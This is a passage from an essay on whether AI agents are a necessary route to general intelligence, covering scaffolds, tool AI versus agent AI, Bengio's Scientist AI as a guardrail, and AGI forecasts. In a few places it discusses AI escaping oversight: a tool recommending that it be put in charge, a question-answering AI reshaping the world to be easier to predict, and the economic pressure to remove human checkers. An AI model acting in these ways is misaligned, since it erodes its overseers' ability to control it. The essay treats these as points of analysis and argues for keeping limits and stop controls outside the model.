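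*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a closely related design with three parts, one that reacts, one that simulates and one that regulates. It cites a forthcoming proof that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any way of choosing actions makes the result no worse, and makes it better whenever the simulation finds an improvement. The benefit depends heavily on the model's accuracy. In the earlier example, the boat missed the jetty despite careful planning because the plan underestimated the current.

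*Autoreflection* (2026) explains that OpenClaw, an open framework for running agents, stores an agent's identity, memory and personality outside the model, in text files that anyone with access can edit. One file describes how the agent appears to the world, and another holds a version of its history. The framework works with any language model, so the owner can replace the model without changing the agent's name or memories.

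Relying on instructions in an external file doesn't obviously make an agent less intelligent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent's behavior as the product of both the model's parameters and the scaffold. If developers move an instruction from a file into the weights by training, and the agent behaves exactly as before, it will score the same on every test of ability. An external file can also change with experience. OpenClaw agents often compress their own history, and an agent allowed to edit its instructions has some control over them.

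People, like models, depend partly on outside support. *Autoreflection* cites the view, which goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that children acquire a sense of self from other people, who name them and hold them accountable before they have one. Adults rely on calendars, job descriptions and colleagues to keep them on course.

Xing and colleagues have a stronger case about situations that nobody planned for. A workflow designed for repairing software may be useless for running a café, and the agent can't redesign it unless the scaffold allows that. A system that regulates itself could decide that a problem needs more planning, or that it should stop and ask. This supports the demand for learned self-regulation, which Mona lacked when it ordered the eggs, but self-regulation doesn't require the system to have an identity of its own.

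### Whether general intelligence needs goals of its own

Much of the dispute depends on which goals a system must set for itself. An agent that repairs a sales report gets its overall goal from a person but sets smaller ones along the way without being asked, such as writing a test that reproduces the fault. A system that couldn't set such goals would fail at most long tasks, so general intelligence requires this ability, and today's agents already have it to some degree.

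Overall goals are different, because an agent can be intelligent even if someone else sets them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent by its capacity to decide what to do to pursue goals "it has been given". A hired architect who would never have thought of building a fire station can still design an excellent one, and is no less intelligent because the client chose the project. People did not choose their most basic goals either, since hunger and curiosity came from evolution.

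A system doesn't need goals of its own to judge which research problems are worth working on. The best argument that it does is that deciding what to work on is a large part of research. But a person can ask the system to propose ten problems, explain why they matter and choose one. If it chooses well, it has the necessary judgment, and if it chooses badly, a drive to pursue its choices would not help. Without its own goals, the system would make equally good proposals but lack the tendency to start work on its own, which affects how much supervision it needs and matters a great deal for safety.

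The design from Xing and colleagues is therefore better evidence about what autonomy requires than about what general intelligence requires. It also supports the interim claim less than the paper's tone suggests. A language model could still supply much of the knowledge in a Goal-Identity-Configurator, and developers could add a world model or a configurator to existing agents one at a time. Today's agents would then have developed into the new design, much as the route claim predicts. Xing and colleagues want these more autonomous systems to remain under human oversight, so people would keep some control over the systems' goals.

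### Scaffolds that better models no longer need

The paper's submitter writes in a summary posted with it that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves" (a harness is another word for a scaffold). People who don't object to today's agents often agree. They expect that, with more training, the same models will do what the scaffold does now.

One part of the scaffold in Intent, a program that coordinates many agents, looks temporary. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) summarizes a talk about building Intent that Clement Pang gave at a November event on large-scale agents. Models often stop early because they wrongly treat a job as finished. Intent keeps a graph of tasks, and when a finished task makes others possible, it adds a hint that there is more to do. This makes the model seem smarter than it is. A model that could tell when a job was finished wouldn't need the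 hint, and Pang warned that such tricks don't stay useful for long.

Developers are training models to do more of the work that the software around them now does. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes a phase in which developers train models through interaction, so that abilities such as recovering from errors may gradually become partly learned. It also describes software scaffolds that improve while the model stays fixed. Developers who can't retrain a model will keep building software around it, and some of what they build will become training data for the next model.

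Measurements of simple and elaborate scaffolds support the same conclusion, though some are better controlled than others. The 45% threshold for teams is the best controlled result, since every design had the same budget, tools and prompts. OpenAI's written skills helped earlier models but hindered Astra. However, the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that even a very strong model can perform much worse when software discards its reasoning.

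A single model may also take over some of the work of a team of agents. The Living Library quotes an essay that describes "microsocieties" inside reasoning models, in addition to the societies of agents that people assemble. On this view, several perspectives can interact within one model's written reasoning, much as one agent in a scaffold might propose a plan and another criticize it. If so, a single model has already learned part of the division of labor that Liao and colleagues assign to the graph.

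A separate critic still has the advantage of not knowing the first agent's reasoning. Wroblewski reports that code reviewers which had never seen the discussion behind a program regularly noticed an option that the original agent had not considered. A single model that has just written 50 pages of reasoning can't easily review its own work without being influenced by that reasoning, so this part of the scaffold may remain useful even with much better models.

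### What would be left of an agent

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* defines an agent as a model and a harness, the software around the model, and allows the harness to be empty. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* says that a language model without stored state is not an agent, because it has no memory and doesn't pursue goals from one interaction to the next. The two definitions are compatible if the model itself acquires a lasting memory, but until then something outside the model has to store its memory.

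An agent's loop of acting and observing can't move entirely into the model, although the reasoning can and largely has. At each step, the model picks an action and the world returns an observation. The model can't compute that observation from what it already knows, or there would be no reason to act. A system that ran the whole loop internally would be a question-answering system that thinks for a long time. Even a model that needed no plans, reminders or critics would need a connection that carries out its actions and returns the results. A person's body serves roughly the same purpose, as does a computer with a login for office work.

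A system with a very thin scaffold would therefore still be an agent. If better models absorb everything else, the agents now on sale will look outdated, but their successors will run the same basic loop with more of the skill in the model's weights. The claim that agents are an interim stage would then be true of current products, but it would not support the idea that AI will reach general intelligence by some other route.

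People may want to keep some parts of the scaffold outside the model even when the model could take them over, most clearly permissions, spending limits and the ability to stop a run. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* argues that existing operating systems check individual operations but have no good way to represent authority that depends on a goal, such as permission to spend money only on food for the café. It adds that software should enforce resource limits in advance, because reacting after an agent has used too much is too late. Training a model to respect a budget is worthwhile, but only a limit outside the model will stop it if it misjudges what it has spent.

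## General intelligence without agents

Developers can also leave out the agent loop and use even a very capable model only to answer questions. Several researchers have proposed building general intelligence this way, usually because they think fully autonomous agents would be too dangerous. That danger is not evidence about whether general intelligence requires agents, but if one of these designs could match people across cognitive tasks, agents would not be necessary.

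### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of an organization that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reprinted for discussion in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the organization neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

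Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his general account, which Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the existing data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user its answer, the likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score for each. He believed a tool AGI was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

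If all the intelligence is in the calculation, Karnofsky is right and acting is optional. But relying on "the existing data" is doubtful. Google Maps can rank routes because other people have surveyed the roads and other phones send traffic data. A system that can act may be able to get better data before it calculates again.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a collection of AI tools that he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does one kind of bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, and some develop new services. The collection is general because it can produce a service for any task, although no part has broad, lasting goals. Drexler allowed for services that act, as long as their jobs were limited in scope and time.

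As Gwern notes, Drexler also expected narrow systems to outcompete general ones economically, but so far they haven't. One language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. Drexler's point about generality doesn't depend on that prediction, but his design limits what agents are used for more than it removes them, because a service that develops other services has to work in an agent's loop. It has to build something, test it, see what went wrong and try again.

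### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Bengio has compared today's chatbots to actors, who imitate people, and the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who studies them. If a thousand websites say that a diet cures cancer, a system that imitates text may repeat the claim. A Scientist AI would treat the websites as evidence that people make the claim, which they might do even if it were false.

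The design has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories that could explain the data. It should propose each theory *T* in proportion to its probability given the data *D*:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*T*) × P(*D* | *T*)

P(*T*) is the theory's probability before the data, which is higher for simpler theories, and P(*D* | *T*) measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by weighing the theories:

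P(answer | question, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(answer | question, *T*)

No computer can add up every possible theory, so developers would train a neural network to estimate the result.

Suppose the tomato plants in a greenhouse are turning yellow, and the world model produces three theories. The table gives the probability of each theory and the chance that a plant would recover within two weeks under each of two treatments.

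| Theory | Probability | Recovery with fertilizer | Recovery if the soil dries out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too much water | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Too little nitrogen | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| A virus | 20% | 5% | 5% |

If the grower asks whether fertilizer will work, the system weights each theory's prediction by that theory's probability, instead of treating the most probable theory as certain. This gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or a 30% chance that fertilizer will work. The chance that drying out the soil will work is 49%.

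The same numbers can rank experiments by the expected information gain defined earlier. Treating one plant with fertilizer would reduce the uncertainty about the cause by 0.37 bits on average, and letting its soil dry out would reduce it by 0.57 bits, so drying is the better experiment. This score includes no reward for making the plant healthy. A system designed to produce green leaves could recommend buying new plants, which would achieve its goal but provide no information about what was wrong with the old ones.

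The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid having a goal of gaining information because developers would train it to estimate each experiment's value accurately when asked, and would not reward it for what it learned afterward. People or other machines would decide whether to run the experiment. A system trained to gain as much knowledge as possible over many experiments would have such a goal, and it might do strange things to achieve it. Gwern cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that a question-answering AI could make its job easier by changing the world into something simpler to predict.

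The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show that a system built this way would be generally intelligent. The equations define the right answer, but no one knows how well a network can approximate it for a hard scientific question. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. One intended use is as a guardrail for agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. This could work even if the Scientist AI were much less capable than a general intelligence, because judging one proposed action is a narrower job than doing all of the agent's work. A successful guardrail would therefore be only modest evidence against the claim that agents are a necessary step toward general intelligence.

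### Why people prefer systems that act

Gwern thinks tools will lose to agents for two reasons, and the first is economic. People use a tool because they want something done. In his example, people want to get somewhere without driving, not to get good driving advice from Google Maps.

Keeping a person in the process also slows it down proportionally more as the AI gets faster. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to draft a reply to a customer, and a person takes another ten to check it. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the total falls only from 20 minutes to 10.1. Removing the checker would then cut the total to six seconds, whereas before the speedup it would only have halved it.

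The person who checks an AI's suggestions may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

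Recent evidence from programming supports the prediction that people will choose agents. Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025, and that users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Its analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. The sessions were interactive, so users were still involved. Many of them seem to want an agent that carries out the steps while they direct it, which falls between Karnofsky's tool and full autonomy.

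Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. But even if he is right about the market, he has shown only that companies will build agents, not that general intelligence requires them. People would prefer an agent to an equally intelligent tool because the agent saves them work.

### Choosing what to compute, read and try

Gwern's second argument does bear on whether agents are necessary. He thinks agents will also be more *intelligent* than tools, because choices about what to compute, learn from and try are actions, and a system that chooses well will reason and learn better.

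He offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the possible agents include all the possible tools. If *V* is performance, then

max *V* over agents ≥ max *V* over tools.

Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also allows agents and tools to perform equally well, and it doesn't establish how well either performs. If general intelligence required a score of 90, and the best agent scored 99 and the best tool 95, both would qualify. Showing that agents are necessary would require the much stronger result that every tool falls below the standard.

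The examples are more persuasive than the proof. Suppose a 1,000-meter buried cable has a single break, and an engineer can dig anywhere and test whether the signal gets that far. Testing at every meter would take 999 tests. Testing at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the break, and so on, would locate the break to within a meter in ten tests. This is a simple case of active learning, in which a learner chooses its own examples. Gwern cites theoretical work in which the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

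He also points out that records from experts have gaps where a learner may need help. Good drivers rarely skid, so a system trained only on their driving has few examples of skids and may respond badly to one. A system that chooses its own examples, perhaps in a simulator, can look for the situations it handles worst.

These examples show that choosing well can help a great deal, but they involve acting in different senses. The table groups some of the choices Gwern discusses by how they affect the world outside the computer.

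| What the system chooses | Effect outside the computer | Can a question-answering system do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | None | Yes, language models do this for every token |
| How long to reason | None | Yes |
| Which existing examples to train on | None | Developers' software can do it during training |
| What to look up | Little | Yes, if a person or a search program fetches it |
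| Which experiment to run | Possibly large | It can choose, but someone else must run it |

Attention, a mechanism in nearly every modern language model, makes the first choice. If attention counts as acting, then ordinary chatbots and Karnofsky's tools also act, and the claim that agents are necessary no longer excludes any system anyone has proposed. The last two choices are closer to what people usually mean by acting, but a Scientist AI can make them too, in the form of an answer. The engineer looking for the broken cable would need just as few tests if a program's output showed where to dig.

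The delay from human approval matters more in some cases than others. Taking five minutes to approve each experiment hardly slows a two-week greenhouse trial. But if a system selects a million training examples a day, approving one day's choices at five minutes each would take nine and a half years, so those choices have to be automatic. A system that repeatedly picks examples, measures how much it has learned and picks again meets the usual definition of an agent, though its actions affect only its own training.

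AlphaGo is Gwern's best example of this kind. It first learned to predict human moves, as a pure tool would, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. This is strong evidence that acting during training can produce abilities that records of human games alone didn't. Yet the finished system only had to output moves. When it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, a DeepMind researcher, Aja Huang, placed its stones on the board.

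It therefore seems plausible that developing a general intelligence requires, at some stage, a process that chooses, observes the result and chooses again. This is weaker than the claim that the finished system must be an agent, because a developer could train a model by trial and error and then use it only to answer questions.

### Turning answers into an agent

A question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent by adding a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next step toward a goal, carries out each answer and reports the result back to it.

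A simple program could turn even a Scientist AI into part of an agent. In the greenhouse, the program could ask for the probability that the leaves will be green in two weeks after each of three actions. The answers would be 30% for fertilizing, 49% for drying out the soil and nearly 100% for buying new plants. If the program then carries out the action with the highest probability, it will order new plants. The preference for green leaves comes from the program's rule for choosing an action, not from the Scientist AI's answers.

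*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool might recommend turning it into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan they could carry out with their resources, those resources include the AI itself, and the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge.

The program that turns a good question-answering system into an agent seems to add almost no intelligence. If a model's answers are good enough to run a café, the model could already judge what the café needed before anyone connected it to the suppliers. One could also conclude that agency is essential, because any sufficiently good question-answering system could become an agent, but that reading seems further from the truth.

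The essential ability is deciding well what to do next, and the loop doesn't supply it. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran in the same basic kind of loop when METR measured their time horizons, yet Claude Opus 4.6's was about 200 times as long. Most of the difference must have come from better models, which developers produced partly by training them in such loops. So agency is easy to add to a system that already gives good advice about what to do, but building such a system may be hard.

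Gwern was surprised by how little agent training was needed to get started. He had thought the idea that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after training only to predict text. This also makes the distinction between tools and agents less useful for predicting danger, since a customer can quickly turn a tool into an agent after buying it.

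### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The claim that agents are necessary would be harder to defend if systems could do the hardest intellectual work without acting. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good test case.

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the *n* variables satisfies all of them. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Researchers knew faster methods, but the hypothesis said that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm as

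2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

multiplied by a power of the input's size. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. This refutes the hypothesis, along with a stronger version of it, and removes the support for many results about how hard other problems are. It doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic later released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs that aim for simplicity rather than the best running time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts would help turn into understanding. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, two of the experts who agreed to study the proof, had introduced the hypothesis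 in 1999.

OpenAI's description of the manuscripts doesn't settle how much its system worked out by reasoning and how much it left to tools, but the result provides a clue. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so OpenAI's system can't have discovered that the algorithm was faster by running and timing it. It had to reason about how the algorithm would behave on such inputs, though it could still have used tools for smaller calculations.

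A second clue is that OpenAI's version of the proof for the proof checker Lean has a slightly weaker running time, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026). Szeider confirms that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, and the weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis. But if the system had found the whole argument by submitting attempts to Lean, the two bounds would probably match, so the sharper one probably came from ordinary mathematical reasoning.

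OpenAI said more about how it produced an earlier batch of results, released on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. That is a success rate of roughly 9%, which matches the "under 10%" in Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, while Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all" did.

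To get those results, OpenAI needed neither a swarm of agents nor a person to steer the work partway through. It needed many attempts, but at different problems, and a failure on one problem doesn't help a separate run on the next. The use of a single prompt is weaker evidence that the model worked without tools, because an agent can use tools thousands of times before it returns an answer. OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis three weeks later, and may have reached it differently.

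OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May is a clearer example of reasoning without tools. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had no special training for mathematics and no scaffold to search through proof strategies. The prompt can supply some of the persistence such work requires. After OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". Such instructions are only text, which a question-answering system can process as well as an agent can.

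### Whether long reasoning counts as acting

Someone who thinks agents are necessary could reply that the model in May was acting. It had a goal, tried one approach and switched to another when the first failed. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, which treats each token the model writes as an action.

The resemblance is real, but there is an important difference in what the system can find out. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *Q* the question, *M* the model's weights and *R* everything the model writes while it reasons. If the model has no tools, *R* depends only on *Q*, *M* and perhaps some random numbers, so

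I(*W*; *R* | *Q*, *M*) = 0.

Here I stands for information in bits. The equation means that the reasoning contains no information about the world beyond what was already in the question and the weights. Reasoning can draw out what that information implies, which may be very hard to see, but it can't add new information. Thinking longer won't reveal whether the tomato plants have waterlogged roots if nothing in the question or the training bears on it.

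This limit hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof follows from the axioms. For the same reason, the missing details about the Exponential Time Hypothesis are less important than they seem. A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules to a proof, so the model could in principle do the same check itself, though much more slowly and with more mistakes. Even if OpenAI's system used a proof checker at every step, this saved effort and caught errors without adding any information about the world that the system couldn't have reached by reasoning.

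If private reasoning counts as acting, the unit distance proof is not a counterexample to the necessity claim. But a Scientist AI that spends a week searching for theories would then be acting too, so the claim would not rule out Bengio's proposal, as it is supposed to. If private reasoning doesn't count, a system has already done research of the highest quality without acting, at least during use, though in a field where it had every fact it needed from the start.

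Most cognitive work requires information that someone has to act to get. If a grower asks a Scientist AI, which answers questions but doesn't act, whether overwatering is turning a plant's leaves yellow, it can weigh the available evidence and put the probability at 49%. The estimate will stay there until somebody lets the soil dry out and reports what happened to the plant.

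## How agents have shaped forecasts of general intelligence

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they disagree about whether today's agents are a step toward it. If they are, a forecaster can estimate a date by extending the trend in agents' performance, but that trend may be almost no guide if a different design is going to replace them.

### What better agents should change

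Suppose a forecaster gives the route claim a 70% chance of being true. She expects AGI in 4 years if it holds and in 15 years if it doesn't, so her average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.3 years. Then a company releases an agent that can do much longer programming jobs than earlier agents could. The table shows several ways she might respond.

| Her response | Chance of the route claim | Years if it holds | Years if it doesn't | Average |
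| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 70% | 4 | 15 | 7.3 |
| Agents are ahead of schedule | 70% | 3 | 15 | 6.6 |
| The route claim is more likely | 80% | 4 | 15 | 6.2 |
| Agents will speed up research on other designs | 70% | 4 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Agents will draw money away from other designs | 70% | 4 | 18 | 8.2 |

If the agent arrived when the forecaster expected it, she has no reason to change her forecast, however impressive the agent is. If it came early, she can shorten the 4 years.

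She should raise her 70% probability for the route claim only if the new agent was more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose she thought such an agent was 90% likely if the claim was true and 60% likely if it was false. By Bayes' rule, her odds rise from 7:3 to 10.5:3, or about 78%. But many people who reject the claim also expect agents to keep getting better at programming, because computers can check the results. If she thought the agent was 90% likely either way, she should stay at 70%.

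An agent that learned an unfamiliar job over several months would be much better evidence. She might put the chance of seeing one within two years at 50% if the route claim is true and 10% if it is false. Seeing one would then raise her confidence in the claim to 92%, and two years without one should lower it to 56%.

The last row of the table follows from François Chollet's complaint in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). If he is right, commercially successful agents could delay AGI by keeping researchers and money away from better ideas.

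The average of 7.3 years is also misleading, because she expects AGI in either 4 years or 15. Forecasters often publish a median instead. Hers is 4 years if she gives the route claim a probability above 50%, but 15 if she lowers that to 49%. Real forecasters spread each possibility over many years, which makes the jump smaller, but a modest change in their views about agents can still change a published date substantially.

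### Early predictions about agents

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five stages on the way to AGI. The stages were chatbots, "reasoners", agents, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second.

This has been a fairly accurate forecast of the order in which products would appear. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, and agents came into wide use later. But a system doesn't have to finish one stage before it starts the next, and agents, third on the list, turned out not to be a precondition for everything after them. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture did an innovator's work without tools, when the agents running a café and a shop were still making elementary mistakes.

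Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put a date on the third stage in his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, writing that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This happened somewhat late and mainly among programmers, who began to find agents really useful near the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Greg Brockman told Thompson that there was "some truth" in the criticism that OpenAI had been late to agents.

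Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, thought that talk of a year of agents was premature. In an October 2025 interview titled *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, he told Patel that this would be the decade of agents. He meant agents that a company could employ like interns, and he said they still lacked abilities such as continual learning and competent use of a computer.

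It is too early to judge a ten-year forecast, but computer use has developed much faster than continual learning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and Brockman says computer use has "crossed the threshold" for him. For continual learning, agents still rely mostly on notes and long contexts. The need for supervision also remains a problem. In September, Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

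Companies now sell agents to the general public for this kind of errand. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

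These figures show that agents have become a mass product, so Altman's forecast was broadly right. But the figures are weak evidence about AGI, because someone can set up an agent in a few minutes and then hardly use it. A forecaster would learn more from the share of tasks that people let agents finish without checking on them.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast built on agents. In its scenario, agents start as unreliable assistants, take over programming, and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows.

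The forecasters have since defined the stages more precisely. In their definition, an "Automated Coder" exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also assessed their own scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimating in August that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of its pace. They considered the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and the section on the middle of the year less so. China had not, as far as they knew, merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario supposed. Their biggest error was expecting a survey to show people caring much more about AI, when it showed no change.

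A chart from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, shows three of the authors moving their dates later during 2025, and two of them moving theirs earlier again in early 2026. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected, including on METR's time horizons.

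One of Kokotajlo's changes was a judgment about how much ability a job requires, which he could not have taken from a trend line. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

News reports on these forecasts have sometimes been out of date. In October 2026, Voss wrote that Kokotajlo had pushed his estimate for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January, but did not mention that Kokotajlo had moved his dates closer in April. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project had already complained of "substantial errors" in stories about its revisions.

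By August, the authors had lost some confidence in time horizons, because they could not tell which horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation of programming. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

*u*(*t*) − 1 = (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

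Here *u*₀ is today's uplift, *t* is the time from now in months, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part of the uplift above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The result depends on the uplift from AI, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is April 2030. The two dates are less than three years apart, which is fairly close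 given how much the starting estimates differ, but this holds only if the doubling continues at the same rate.

The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement seems weaker evidence than he suggests, because time horizons, uplift and revenue all rise when coding agents improve. The methods can therefore all be accurate about programming and still be a poor guide to other work.

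The harder step comes after the Automated Coder, when an AI that can program has to become one that matches top experts at nearly everything. The forecast assumes that automated research will speed up this step. This makes the forecast less vulnerable to the interim claim than it first appears, because the automated researchers could discover the design that replaces them. In preliminary results cited in the forecast, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. But these results come from verifiable tasks, so they don't show how well the model would choose experiments when nobody can check the answer.

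Brendan Halstead, the August update's third author, lowered the probabilities he got from the model to allow for what it may have missed. He cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All the August forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, AGI could arrive years later than forecast even if the forecast was right about agents.

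### The declarations of September 2026

Demis Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though he now thought 2029 was possible. He said agents were "really happening now" and that one could imagine how useful they would be in another year. He was more cautious about AI improving itself. He called the current stage "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers more productive but AI systems do not yet improve on their own.

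Gary Marcus uses a phrase much like Hassabis's "practice run" but makes almost the opposite forecast. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argues that language models will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could. Unlike Hassabis, who thinks society is practicing for stronger versions of the same technology, Marcus thinks it is preparing for a different one.

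In April 2026, Brockman put AGI in the future, but he no longer does. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In his interview with Thompson, he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

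Brockman can say this partly because he doesn't require the kind of continual learning that Hassabis and Sutton want. He told Thompson that whether a model stores memories in its weights or in written notes is a detail, as long as the system learns and adapts as people would expect. He also said that notes had taken agents much further than seemed reasonable. He has declared success too early unless notes are enough, in which case the most commonly cited obstacle to AGI is largely gone.

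Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", but did not define AGI. He had made the same claim in March. R&D World reports that his standard then was an agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly and then "kind of dies away". He gave 100,000 such agents a 0% chance of building Nvidia. TechSpot (2026) adds that he had pointed to the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw. His March claim was therefore based on agents, but its standard was well below what most researchers mean by AGI.

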